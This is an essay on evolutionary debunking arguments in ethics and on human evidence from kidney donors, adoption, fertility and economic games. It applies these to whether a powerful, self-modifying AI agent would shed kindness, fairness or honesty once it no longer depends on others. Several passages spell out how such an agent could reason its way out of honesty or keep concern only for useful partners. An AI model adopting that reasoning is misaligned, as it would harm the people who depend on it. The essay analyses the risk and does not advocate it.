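Sharon Street developed a similar argument independently of Joyce. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from judgements that people make in many cultures and periods, including that we have a reason to treat people well if they have treated us well, and a reason to shun or punish those who deliberately harm us. Street explains both by reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours that Trivers described.

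Street thinks selection shaped our moral opinions indirectly. In her view, we inherit simpler and older tendencies rather than the opinions themselves, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a companion who groomed it should get some help in return. These tendencies then influenced the judgements humans made once they could put reasons into words. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that killing offspring they hadn't fathered was called for, and our considered morality would probably look different too.

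She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right regardless of what anyone values or would value after reflection. A realist has to explain how selection's influence on our values relates to the independent truths about what is good or right.

If the realist says that selection has no relation to the truth about value, then it pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat whose crew want to reach Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck, so most of our values are probably mistaken. The realist may hope that careful reasoning can correct our values, as a compass helps a crew correct its course. Street replies that we can only test a value judgement against other value judgements. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be correcting one distorted judgement with another.

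A realist who says instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths is proposing a scientific hypothesis. It competes with a simpler one, that creatures who returned favours did well because of what they got in return. The simpler hypothesis doesn't need moral truths, and it also explains why people so often treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A realist could explain this bias by saying our ancestors saw that outsiders matter less, but few realists would want to say that.

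Street admits that the details of her evolutionary story are speculative. Kahane thinks the story has larger gaps, because values vary too much between and within cultures for selection to explain all of them directly. If selection explains only some, we might reasonably trust each value less in proportion to selection's influence on it. That wouldn't protect trust in reciprocity much, since reciprocity is among the values that evolutionary theory explains best.

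Street points out that the dilemma also arises for any other cause that had a large enough influence on our values, if the best explanation of that influence doesn't involve independent moral truths. An agent that got its values from its upbringing, or from rewards in training, could face the same problem.

### Why Street can keep her values

Street finds the conclusion that most of our values are mistaken so implausible that she rejects realism instead. On her view, what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. On one version, which she uses as an illustration, an agent has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, it would still judge that it has one.

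On this view, people can still make mistakes about values. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would give up that thought after comparing it with the rest of his values. But selection supplied the values we start from when we reflect, and it can't have led those values as a whole away from the truth, because there was no truth independent of them.

An agent that agrees with Street can therefore learn exactly how its fairness evolved and go on being fair. It would give up fairness only if its other values outweighed it when the agent considered them together, which is the possibility that worries Soares.

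Kahane notes the odd consequence that whether an agent should revise its values after learning their history depends on its theory of what values are. Two agents could have the same values and know the same biology, yet only the one that thought its idea of fairness had to match an independent truth would have a reason to worry.

### Beliefs and desires

A value can also be a desire, and a desire isn't a claim that something is true. Ben may want Ann to have enough to eat without having a view on whether he ought to want it. If he wants this for her sake, his desire doesn't depend on a belief about how he came to have it.

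Joyce's example works differently if the pill produces a desire. Suppose someone slipped Ben a pill years ago that made him fond of Ann. When he finds out, he may be angry with whoever did it and wonder what else they did to him. But he is still fond of Ann, and he can't look up whether his fondness is correct. Kahane makes the related point that a debunking argument can undermine our belief that an attitude is justified without showing that the attitude is unjustified.

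The agent with 100 units and a *w* of 2 scores sharing at 110 and keeping everything at 100. If *w* just measures how much the agent wants its partner to do well, learning that *w* came from selection doesn't change either score.

Now suppose the agent uses that weight only because it believes its partner's welfare objectively matters that much. If it is 90 percent sure of this, and would otherwise give its partner no weight, its expected *w* is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and sharing scores 108. If a debunking argument cuts its confidence to 40 percent, its expected *w* falls to 0.8, sharing scores only 98, and the agent keeps everything.

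Ben would be vulnerable in the same way if he neither cared about Ann nor dreaded guilt, but shared the catch because he was convinced that he owed her half. Without that conviction, he would keep the fish, because he gets 5 for keeping them and only 3 for sharing.

Joyce thinks moral judgements in general are like this conviction, because they are supposed to have an authority that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. He concludes that none of them is justified. He still thinks we may have practical reasons to keep using moral language as a fiction. Telling himself that cheating is simply wrong might help Ben resist temptations he would regret giving in to.

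A strong agent may have little use for the fiction that morality is true. If it no longer needs anyone's trust and has perfect self-control, it can do whatever best serves its other desires without pretending. It would still treat its partners well if it wanted them to do well, but their good treatment would then depend on that desire and not on the fiction.

### Keeping only impartial benevolence

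Some philosophers use debunking arguments against some values to defend others. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people would divert it so that it killed one person instead, but would refuse to push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters, but that indirect ways of killing are too recent to provoke the same response. Peter Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing people was available a million years ago.

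In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) apply this approach to a conflict that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick left unresolved. Sidgwick thought reason supported pursuing both one's own good and, impartially, everyone's good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that selection explains why we favour ourselves and those close to us, but not why anyone would believe that each individual's good matters equally. They attribute that belief to our general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things.

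An agent that accepted this argument wouldn't become selfish. The agent with a *w* of 2 would reduce it to 1, because it could no longer justify favouring its partner, and would give every stranger a weight of 1 too. It would then be indifferent between keeping 10 units and handing them over, since both options score 100. It would still give up 3 units to bring someone else 10, for a score of 97 + 10 = 107, whether that was its partner or a stranger. Strangers might therefore gain a great deal, though its partner would lose some special treatment.

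Kahane doubts that impartial benevolence can be justified if ordinary kindness is discredited by its evolutionary origin. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone points out that his backyard isn't special, so if he should count any grass, he should count all of it. That follows, but if counting the grass in one yard is pointless, so is counting the grass in all of them. Similarly, if the evolutionary origin of our concern for friends discredits it, we can't justify that concern by extending it to everyone.

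De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that they aren't extending a feeling, because reason recognizes the impartial principle directly. Kahane grants this in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) but raises another problem. The principle that everyone's good matters equally doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To act on it, an agent also needs to believe something like "suffering is bad". Few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants.

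If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, we must give up the belief that suffering is bad, and a benevolent person has little left to aim for. If we may keep that belief because it seems so clearly true, people to whom it seems just as clear that they owe their friends something extra may keep theirs too. It is hard to see how Singer could avoid this dilemma without giving up the assumption his argument against favouritism depends on.

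### Self-interest has the same kind of origin

Selection produced our self-interest as well as our fairness. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter argue that animals that cared more about themselves generally left more offspring, so evolution would have made us feel that we have a special reason to care about our own pain and death, whether or not we have one. An agent that distrusts its fairness because selection produced it therefore can't treat self-interest as a neutral position to fall back on.

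Kahane shows that Greene's argument can easily be used against concern for others. Greene asks whether we can comfortably ignore distant people in desperate need if we feel so little for them only because of an accident of human evolution. An egoist could ask whether he must make sacrifices for others just because an accident of evolution made him feel for them. But we can ask the same question about the egoist's concern for himself.

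The calculation for the uncertain agent left this out, because it treated the agent's own units as certain to matter. Suppose the agent believes with probability *p* that its partner's units objectively matter, and with probability *q* that its own do. Its expected score is then

*q* × its own units + 2*p* × the partner's units

The agent shares whenever 2*p* is greater than *q*, where *p* is the probability that its partner matters and *q* is the probability that it matters itself. If debunking cuts both probabilities from 90 to 40 percent, sharing scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 44 and keeping everything scores 40, so the agent still shares. It keeps everything only if it doubts that its partner matters but remains sure that it matters itself. If both probabilities fell to 0, every option would score 0, and the agent would have no more reason to delete its concern for its partner than to keep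 it.

But some values may be more vulnerable to the argument than others with the same kind of origin. Most people eat because they are hungry, not because they believe that their survival is objectively valuable. The Ben who shares only out of conviction believes that Ann should get half of the fish but wants all of it, and a debunking argument can undermine only the belief. If it does, he will end up selfish, even though the argument gave him no reason to think that selfishness was justified. The same argument would lead an agent that loved its partners but looked after itself only out of duty to neglect itself.

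Rational egoism is the doctrine that an agent has reason to promote only its own good. It goes further than ordinary self-interest and may be harder to explain by evolution. Kahane points out that pure egoists would probably have done badly in our ancestors' small, close communities, and he cites Frank's work on emotions in support. He thinks that evolution may, if anything, explain why most people reject egoism.

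Crisp (2025) agrees that egoism resists debunking at least as well as impartial benevolence does, in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which revisits de Lazari-Radek and Singer's article of the same title. Selection should have produced people who favour themselves and their relatives to some degree, which neither doctrine recommends. Crisp adds that an egoist could dismiss the usefulness of self-interest as irrelevant, just as the usefulness of arithmetic gives us no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

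Crisp has nevertheless become less sympathetic to egoism. He imagines a planet of rational beings who waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others and attach no importance to whose good it is. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful beings. He also thinks that egoism depends on a common-sense idea of a lasting self, which may not survive examination. These considerations could move a powerful agent away from selfishness, but they are ordinary philosophical arguments about value and identity that depend little on evolution.

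### Replies from realists

Realists have tried to escape Street's dilemma by explaining how our moral beliefs could match independent moral truths even though selection didn't favor beliefs for being true. In 2010, David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg each proposed that a third factor might explain the match.

Enoch's third factor is survival. If survival is generally good, and selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, selection will tend to produce beliefs that are roughly right about what is good. In Wielenberg's example, the mental abilities that allow creatures to think about rights might also give them rights. If so, any creature that could believe it had rights would be correct.

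Both replies assume some moral truth to show that we are good at recognizing moral truths. Their defenders answer that we also can't show our senses are reliable without trusting some of what we perceive, so banning such assumptions would lead to doubt about almost everything. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, likewise argues that Joyce's case depends on what we may assume about moral truth. He thinks some helpful assumptions are reasonable, and that debunkers need to show otherwise without making their own argument unnecessary.

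If such assumptions are legitimate, an agent already confident about fairness can remain so. But Kahane points out that an agent could keep other convictions in the same way, including the conviction that one may put oneself first.

What a strong agent can go on believing also depends on whose survival it assumes is good. If it assumes that anyone's survival is good, it can still believe that its partners' survival is good after they stop being useful. An agent that assumes only that its own survival is good can expect its belief in fairness to be roughly right only where fairness helps it survive.

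### Histories that defend a value

Some philosophers use the origins of a value to defend it. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig imagines a simple community whose members depend on one another for information. They need a way to identify good informants, and he suggests that the concept of knowledge grew out of this need.

Bernard Williams gave a similar account of honesty in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). A person on a hill can see things that people in the valley can't, so everyone benefits from sharing what they see. But each person could do even better by listening to others while keeping useful discoveries secret. Williams argues that this sharing works only if people value truthfulness for its own sake. If Ben told the truth only when he saw some advantage in it, Ann couldn't rely on him when he saw none.

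Matthieu Queloz develops this approach in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021). He calls the function of some values "self-effacing", meaning that the values serve their purpose only if people are not always thinking about it. Frank's account of conscience has the same structure. On this account, an agent that learns why it is honest can answer the suspicion that its honesty is a trick or a confusion by replying that agents in its position needed honesty and needed to care about it for its own sake.

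This defence is much weaker once the need has gone. An agent with cameras on every hill doesn't have to ask anyone what is on the other side. If it valued honesty because creatures who depend on one another's reports need to be honest, it could reply that it no longer depends on anyone's reports. The same reasoning would let it drop a desire for revenge that once deterred its enemies, which most people would regard as an improvement.

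The agent's honesty may still serve its function for others. People in the valley still need to know whether a flood is coming, and they may depend on the agent more than ever. But their need gives the agent a reason to be honest only if it cares about them or believes it ought to help them. If it has lost that concern, the history of how its honesty was selected can't restore it.

Williams thinks that for people to value honesty for its own sake, it must also make sense to them in terms of other things they value. A man might hate the thought of manipulating his friends, or feel that he would be treating them with contempt. Those reasons still apply when he no longer needs information from his friends. They could keep a strong agent honest, but they depend on what the agent still values, so an agent that wanted only resources would not share them.

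### Which agents the argument would move

Learning that fairness came from selection is most likely to make an agent drop it if the agent takes fairness to be an independent truth, has only its intuitions to support that belief, and wants things for itself whether or not it ought to. A reasonably good argument could lead such an agent to give up fairness but keep its selfish desires. If an agent simply wants its partners to do well, learning the same history gives it no reason to stop wanting that.

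An agent that wants to be free of the motives selection gave it would have to consider removing its desire to survive, its curiosity and its pleasure in food along with its kindness. If it removed only its kindness, some preference other than the wish to be free of those motives would be guiding its choice. It would also have to ask where its dislike of inherited motives came from.

Most people's values combine desires with beliefs. A mother feeds her child because she loves the child and also because she believes she ought to. If a philosopher talked her out of the belief, she would still feed the child. Her beliefs about what she ought to do matter more when she deals with people she feels little for, such as a stranger who has left a wallet in her shop. Since a debunking argument targets beliefs, it would do the most damage to how an agent treats those it cares about least.

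## Humans who keep evolved values against their fitness

Humans are the only species known to have worked out how natural selection shaped them. Millions of people have learned that they probably love their children and pity strangers in trouble because such feelings helped their ancestors pass on genes. If learning this usually led people to drop such values, or to keep them only as far as they still served their fitness, we should see it in how they live.

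### Carrying out adaptations

Most people have never tried to increase their reproductive fitness. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". That is, organisms do what the traits built by natural selection prompt them to do, whether or not this still helps them reproduce.

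LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses the example of taste. People who eat too many calories and too few vitamins go on liking cheeseburgers, because taste evolved when rich food was scarce and worth seeking out. If their taste buds tracked fitness, they would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

*The Past Explains the Present*, an earlier paper by Tooby and Cosmides (1990), gives the reasoning behind the claim. An animal gets its genes at conception, and selection shaped those genes in earlier generations, so its behaviour suits the present only as far as the present resembles the past. Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against biologists who described animals as trying to maximize their current fitness. Robin Dunbar, for instance, had suggested that the varied social behaviour within a species comes from one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as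 possible. Tooby and Cosmides accept such descriptions as thought experiments but not as facts. They suspect that these descriptions appeal to people because we like to explain things by goals, and so mistake what selection tends to produce for something the animal wants.

Contraception is hard to reconcile with a rule like Dunbar's. Our ancestors enjoyed sex and grew fond of the babies that followed, which was enough to leave descendants. People still wanted sex once they could reliably avoid having babies. A couple who followed Dunbar's rule would use contraception only if delaying a birth let them raise more children in the end. But many couples use it because they don't want another child, and they don't feel they have defeated the purpose of their desires.

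Sexual desire isn't a cooperative value, though. People who give up something important for a stranger are better evidence about those.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

In February 2025, Aly Coyle gave a kidney to a six-year-old boy in England she didn't know. She was the hundredth person in Northern Ireland to give a kidney to a stranger. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, an article about children who become vegetarian on their own initiative, mentions her case along with estimates of about 4,000 such donations in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022. Doctors call them non-directed donations because the donor doesn't choose who gets the kidney.

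Most living kidney donors give to someone they know. In 2017, only 258 of 5,812 donations were non-directed, meaning the donor did not choose the recipient, according to *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023). Surgeons in the United States transplanted 6,521 kidneys from living donors of all kinds in 2025, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026).

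The psychologist Abigail Marsh has studied these donors for more than a decade. In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), she and her colleagues scanned the brains of 19 donors and 20 people who had never donated an organ while showing them fearful, angry and neutral faces. The donors' right amygdala, a region involved in processing emotion, responded more strongly to fearful faces. WGBH's *The Biology of Altruism* (2014) adds that the donors' amygdala was also larger. Researchers had previously reported the opposite pattern in psychopaths, who are unusually indifferent to other people's distress. The sample was small and the scans took place after the donations, so the study doesn't establish that the brain differences led people to donate.

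Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues measured generosity more directly in 2017, in a study of 21 donors and 39 other people described by Georgetown University. The participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the one closest to them at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100. They then made a series of choices between keeping money and giving some up to benefit someone on the list. Most people give up less as the other person becomes more distant, roughly according to this formula:

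v = V₀ / (1 + k × N)

Here *N* is the other person's place on the list, and *v* is the amount the participant will give up for them. *V₀* is the amount the participant would give up for someone at zero distance, and *k* measures how quickly generosity falls as *N* increases.

Donors gave up as much for person 100 as the others did for person 20. If both groups have the same *V₀*, the donors' *k* is one fifth as large. Suppose *V₀* is $80. An ordinary person with a *k* of 0.05 gives up $40 for person 20 but only about $13 for person 100. A donor with a *k* of 0.01 gives up $40 for person 100.

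These amounts imply a weight *w* that an agent puts on someone else's gains. In one version of the task, the generous option gives $75 to each person. Someone who will give up $40 so that a stranger gets $75 has a *w* of 40/75, or about 0.53, for that stranger. Someone who will give up only $13 has a *w* of about 0.18. Suppose an agent helps whenever *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. With a *w* of 0.53, it would give a kidney if the recipient gained about twice what the donor lost, but with a *w* of 0.18, the gain would have to be between five and six times the loss. Choices about small sums may not carry over to surgery, but the example shows how agents who reason the same way could act very differently because their weights differ.

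Rhoads and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a larger and more varied group of 347 altruists, including 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, as well as heroic rescuers, bone marrow donors and aid workers. They compared them with 207 people who had done none of these things. Five of the six groups of altruists scored higher on "honesty-humility", a questionnaire measure of how unwilling someone is to gain at other people's expense. In the money task, which fewer people completed, four of the six groups, including the kidney donors, were more generous to distant people. The altruists didn't stand out consistently for boldness or self-reported empathy.

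The altruists had already acted when they were tested, so they might have given answers that made them seem generous, to match what they had done. Rhoads and colleagues think this unlikely. The altruists didn't rate themselves especially high on concern for others, and members of the public were mostly wrong when they guessed at such people's personalities, so the altruists weren't just describing a popular idea of a hero. The researchers admit that only a study that tested huge numbers of people before any of them donated could show whether the traits came first.

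### Whether the donation pays in some other way

Here, a kidney donation counts as benefiting the donor only if it brings them resources, safety or offspring. *Living Kidney Donation*, a review of how donors fare, says that many living donors report higher self-esteem afterwards, but by this standard that doesn't make up for the lost kidney.

The loss in fitness may still be small. Donors in one of Marsh's later studies were 54 on average when they took part. Many people that age have finished having children, so an operation would mainly threaten the help they could still give their children and grandchildren. A donation by a 25-year-old who hoped to have a family would be a clearer case of acting against fitness.

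Returned favours are a poor explanation for kidney donations in which donor and recipient never learn each other's names. *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* describes Italian rules that require this anonymity and forbid any reward. Help to relatives can't explain the donations directly either, because the recipients are unrelated. Donors might be acting on a feeling that evolved in small groups, where a person in distress was often a cousin or a neighbour. The feeling would then be an adaptation operating in new conditions, like the taste for cheeseburgers. But Vekaria and colleagues found that donors don't see strangers as any closer to them than other people do, yet care more about them.

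Reputation is harder to rule out, because a donor's friends and employer may hear about the operation even if the recipient never learns who she is. Rhoads and colleagues conclude that reputation and reciprocity alone are insufficient to explain such acts. Their data support this as a claim about motives, but a person can act from real concern and still benefit, and the data don't show whether the donors gained friends, partners or income afterwards.

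Other evidence suggests that the benefit is modest. Kalenscher (2017), commenting on Vekaria's study, notes that people sometimes frown on donating an organ to a stranger. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* (Amormino, Kagel and colleagues) cites experiments in which people judged someone who puts needier strangers ahead of close friends to be less warm, less trustworthy and less attractive as a friend.

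Amormino and colleagues then tested whether donors' relationships suffer. They recruited 59 donors, 71 non-donors, and the closest friend or relative of each. Participants divided money between someone close to them and someone more distant, and the researchers paid out a tenth of the amounts from one randomly chosen decision. Donors were more likely than non-donors to split the money equally instead of favouring the closer person. The researchers found no significant link between this impartiality and relationship quality, though that doesn't prove there is none.

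They also found that the donors' closest companions were unusually impartial. Donors may avoid a social penalty by keeping company with people who share their values, much as Frank's honest people do well by finding one another. If so, their concern for strangers might benefit them slightly by attracting such friends. The donors might also have acquired that concern from their friends.

Culture could sustain the value in that second way. A belief can spread by imitation even if the people who hold it have fewer children, as when a celibate religious order recruits outsiders. Some extreme altruists describe religious commitments or a philosophy of doing the most good. But *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people and found no difference in basic values. The donors did care more about preventing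 harm and agreed more strongly that we should help others regardless of how close they are to us. These results make it less likely that donors all belong to a subculture with its own moral outlook, but they don't show what the donors learned and what they inherited.

A stronger test would compare donors over many years with people who volunteered but couldn't donate, for example because no suitable recipient was found. If the donors ended up with better jobs and more friends, reputation would be a more plausible explanation for donating. For now, there is good evidence that donors care about strangers for the strangers' sake, and weaker evidence that caring this much leaves them worse off overall.

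### Raising someone else's child

Raising an unrelated adopted child takes far longer than donating a kidney. Parents may spend two decades and much of their income on a child who shares no recent ancestors with them. They usually know this from the start, and most would think it strange to love the child less because of it.

Whether adoption lowers the adopters' fitness depends on what they would otherwise have done. A couple who can't have children of their own gives up little reproduction by adopting, although they could have spent the money on nieces and nephews. A couple with two children of their own who adopts a third takes time and money from children who carry their genes. Adoptions by grandparents, aunts and uncles don't belong in this comparison, because those children are relatives.

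An adopted child may also help on the farm or look after the parents in old age. To tell whether parents expected such a return, we could look at whom they adopt and how they behave when the return becomes impossible. Parents who adopt a severely disabled child can't expect much labour or support, and parents who keep caring for an adopted child after learning the child will die young can expect none. Reputation might still explain a public decision to adopt, but it doesn't explain well why parents spend years on care that few others see, such as getting up at night with a child who can't sleep.

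Adoptive parents love their children despite knowing that they have no genetic connection to them, probably because parental love responds to cues such as a baby's face, its crying and daily care. It probably works this way because our ancestors usually cared for babies who were their own or their relatives'. Adoptive parents' love depends about as little on knowledge of the child's genes as the taste for sugar does on knowledge of nutrition.

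### Having fewer children

Low birth rates are the most widespread way that humans depart from fitness. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world average at 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s. A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay the same size. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, which uses the same figures, lists 131 of 237 countries and areas as below that level. They are home to 68 percent of the world's people. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, the average is below 1.

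The United Nations expects the global fertility rate to fall to 2.1 births per woman in 2050. In a paper on the economics of a shrinking world, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick made a newer estimate that puts the rate below replacement already, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

In a country where fertility stays low, small families can't be increasing parents' fitness on average. They could in principle, because parents who have two children instead of six can feed and educate each of them better, and the two might leave more grandchildren than the six would have. But at 1.4 births per woman, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before, so the great-grandchildren's generation is about 30 percent as large as the first.

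The United Nations notes that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want. In a United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, described in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, nearly one in five expected to have no children or fewer than they would like. Housing, money and the lack of a partner therefore explain part of why people have so few children. But most respondents said that two or three children would be ideal, and a healthy couple who wanted as many surviving descendants as possible would usually have more.

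Birth rates tell us little about cooperation. A couple may stop at one child to care for an elderly neighbour or to travel. Both choices reduce their fitness, but only the first is based on a cooperative value. Birth rates support the general claim that people don't pursue fitness as a goal, while the kidney donors and adoptive parents show that the welfare of others can be one of the things people pursue instead.

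### What carries over to an agent that can rewrite itself

People who understand evolution mostly don't take up fitness as an aim. Soares and Yudkowsky observe in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that people thinking about who they want to become would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. Biologists appear to pursue fitness no more than their neighbours do. Knowing what produced a value evidently doesn't make most people value that instead.

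But these people never had fitness as a goal. A biologist who learns the evolutionary reason she loves her daughter doesn't discover a better way of getting something she already wanted. The human record gives no reason to expect an agent to stay kind if it had been kind only to obtain some further end and still wanted that end. An agent whose training had left it with kindness but no desire for the reward that produced it would be much more like the biologist. Its kindness would compete mainly with whatever else it wanted for itself. Humans have competing wants too, yet a person who donates a kidney to a stranger puts the stranger's life ahead of her own comfort and some of her own safety.

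Donors also still live among people they need. A nurse's concern for strangers might make her good at her job, win her loyal friends and one day lead her to give away a kidney. The donation leaves her worse off, but the concern behind it may have brought her benefits many times greater than that loss. Her case shows that a value can survive a single act that harms its holder, but not that it would survive if it stopped benefiting her altogether. Such a value might stop benefiting an agent strong enough to do without friends or an employer.

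The nurse also can't edit her motives, which is the most important difference between her and a self-modifying agent. She can't keep the concern that makes her good at her job and delete the part that extends to patients she doesn't know. Even deliberate efforts to change how much one cares may do little. *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) reports that training in loving-kindness meditation, a practice of wishing other people well, didn't make anyone's choices more generous and only made them feel harder.

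Unlike the nurse, an agent able to rewrite itself could keep its concern for useful partners and remove the rest, even while it still depended on others. Great power without that ability would change an agent less. It might act on its kindness less often, but the kindness would still affect some of its decisions.

The persistence of human kindness could mean that people endorse it or merely that they are stuck with it, and we can't tell which from the donor studies. According to Rhoads and colleagues, donors consistently tell interviewers that they did only what anyone with the same information and opportunity would have done. They don't sound burdened, which is a small hint that they endorse their kindness, but people can also speak this way about habits they have never had the chance to give up.

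## What people do when they could change their values or do not need others

Nate Soares, who expects a powerful AI to shed its kindness, has also imagined offering people a chance to give up something evolution gave them. The offer is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and paintings with a module that serves the same evolutionary purpose. That enjoyment may have evolved because it led our ancestors to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module would find such places more effectively, by mechanical reasoning. The offer also includes an adjustment to keep you exactly as attractive to potential partners, in case you worry that they would find you dull.

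Soares says he would refuse an operation to replace his enjoyment with a module that did as much for his genes. Most people would probably refuse too, because they want the enjoyment itself. He then describes a more extreme offer, which should delight anyone who really wanted reproductive success: you die now, and your atoms are made into something that spreads your genes as efficiently as those atoms can.

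These offers are an easy test of how firmly people hold their values. The reward is fitness, which hardly anyone pursues, so people give up very little by refusing. A harder test would offer something they want. Suppose a saleswoman's sympathy for her customers stops her from selling them insurance they don't need, and a pill would remove the sympathy and double her income. If she refused it, she would give up money she wants in order to stay sympathetic. No such pill is available, but psychologists have asked people about imaginary ones.

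### Drugs that would change who someone is

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own abilities and feelings. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists how people ranked 19 traits, with reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental and empathy and kindness as the most.

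These drugs would have made people kinder, so a wish to protect the people they care about doesn't fully explain their reluctance to take them. Their reluctance resembles that of the agent with a *w* of 0.5, which wouldn't raise its *w* to 2 because it foresaw giving away more than it currently wants to. But people most often cited authenticity as their reason. Someone who wants above all to remain who they are has the same reason to refuse a drug that would make them kinder as one that would make them crueller.

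This reluctance was also easy to overcome. When advertisements described the drugs as enabling people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them, people became more interested and no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits. Moral disapproval strongly predicted whether people wanted a drug to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked about losing traits. They told 209 Americans to imagine pills that permanently remove one feature of a person's mind and leave the rest alone. Participants rated how much the person would change, from 0 percent (the same person as before) to 100 percent (completely different). Some of the averages were:

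| What the pill removes | How much the person would change |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Being a jerk | 64.0% |
| Shyness | 57.3% |
| Ability to appreciate art | 38.7% |
| Memories of commuting to work | 21.7% |

On this measure, losing empathy changes a person far more than losing the ability to appreciate art, and that ability is close to what Soares's module would remove. But the scores measure how central people consider a trait to someone's identity, not whether they would choose to keep it. Being a jerk scores almost the same as empathy, and plenty of people would like to stop being jerks. The scores therefore don't show that people would fight even harder to keep their empathy.

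Strohminger and Nichols found the same pattern in four other studies. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average was 2.3 if Jim thought and acted as before, 3.7 if he had lost his memories, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience. The other three studies concerned a soul moving to a new body, reincarnation, and meeting a friend again after 40 years. This variety makes the pattern more credible, although the same two researchers ran all five studies. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) later called this work perhaps the most direct test of morality's role in identity.

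Participants in all five studies judged other people. Strohminger and Nichols warn that we may judge ourselves differently, since a man who lost his memories might feel more changed than he seemed to his friends. They suggest that morality matters so much in these judgements because we keep track of individuals partly to find good partners, and a person's character is the best guide to how they will treat us. If so, we may learn more from these studies about what Ann looks for in Ben than about what Ben would do if offered the pill.

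### Sharing with someone who cannot refuse

Economists have much more evidence about how people behave, from simple games played for money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. If both players wanted only money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it, because a penny is better than nothing. *Take it or leave it* (Nelissen, 2009) reports that offers are usually close to an equal split, and that responders often reject offers below 30 percent of the sum. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, found that the average offer was 40 percent and that 16 percent of offers were rejected.

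As Nelissen notes, a proposer in the ultimatum game may make a fair offer only to avoid rejection. The dictator game removes this motive because one player decides how to divide the money and the other has to take what she is given. If the two are anonymous and play only once, the dictator doesn't need the other player, since she can't punish or reward him.

Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that 64 percent of dictators gave something and that the average gift, including zeros, was 28.3 percent of the money. Those who gave something therefore gave about 44 percent on average. If these experiments are comparable to the ultimatum games, where the responder can reject the offer, removing that veto lowers the average from 40 percent to 28, so fear of rejection explains some of the sharing but not most of it.

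The weight *w* describes these people poorly. In the dictator game, the recipient gains one unit for each unit the dictator gives up. An agent that adds up weighted units would therefore keep everything if its *w* were below 1 and give everything away if it were above 1. People who give a little under half seem to be following an idea of a fair division. Another experiment supports this. In it, 474 dictators could split 10 euros either equally or eight to two, and the researchers asked some of them to take the recipient's perspective first. Those dictators felt more empathy but didn't split the money more equally.

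The amount people give also depends heavily on the setting. Dictators give about half as much when even the experimenter can't tell who gave what. In a version where they could identify the recipient and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52 percent. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of attempts to reproduce research, describes how Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014. His results held up, with the important exception that dictators give significantly less when they can also take money from the other player.

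That exception is hard to explain if dictators simply want the recipient to do well, because a gift of three euros is just as useful to her when the dictator also has a nastier option. But with that option available, a dictator who gives nothing is behaving moderately rather than as badly as the rules allow. Some dictators may be paying to avoid thinking of themselves as mean, like the Ben who dreads guilt.

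### A bet that the encounter will be repeated

People sometimes give money to strangers they will never meet again, and it isn't obvious why. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign town you don't plan to revisit. He isn't a relative, he can't repay you, and nobody you know is watching.

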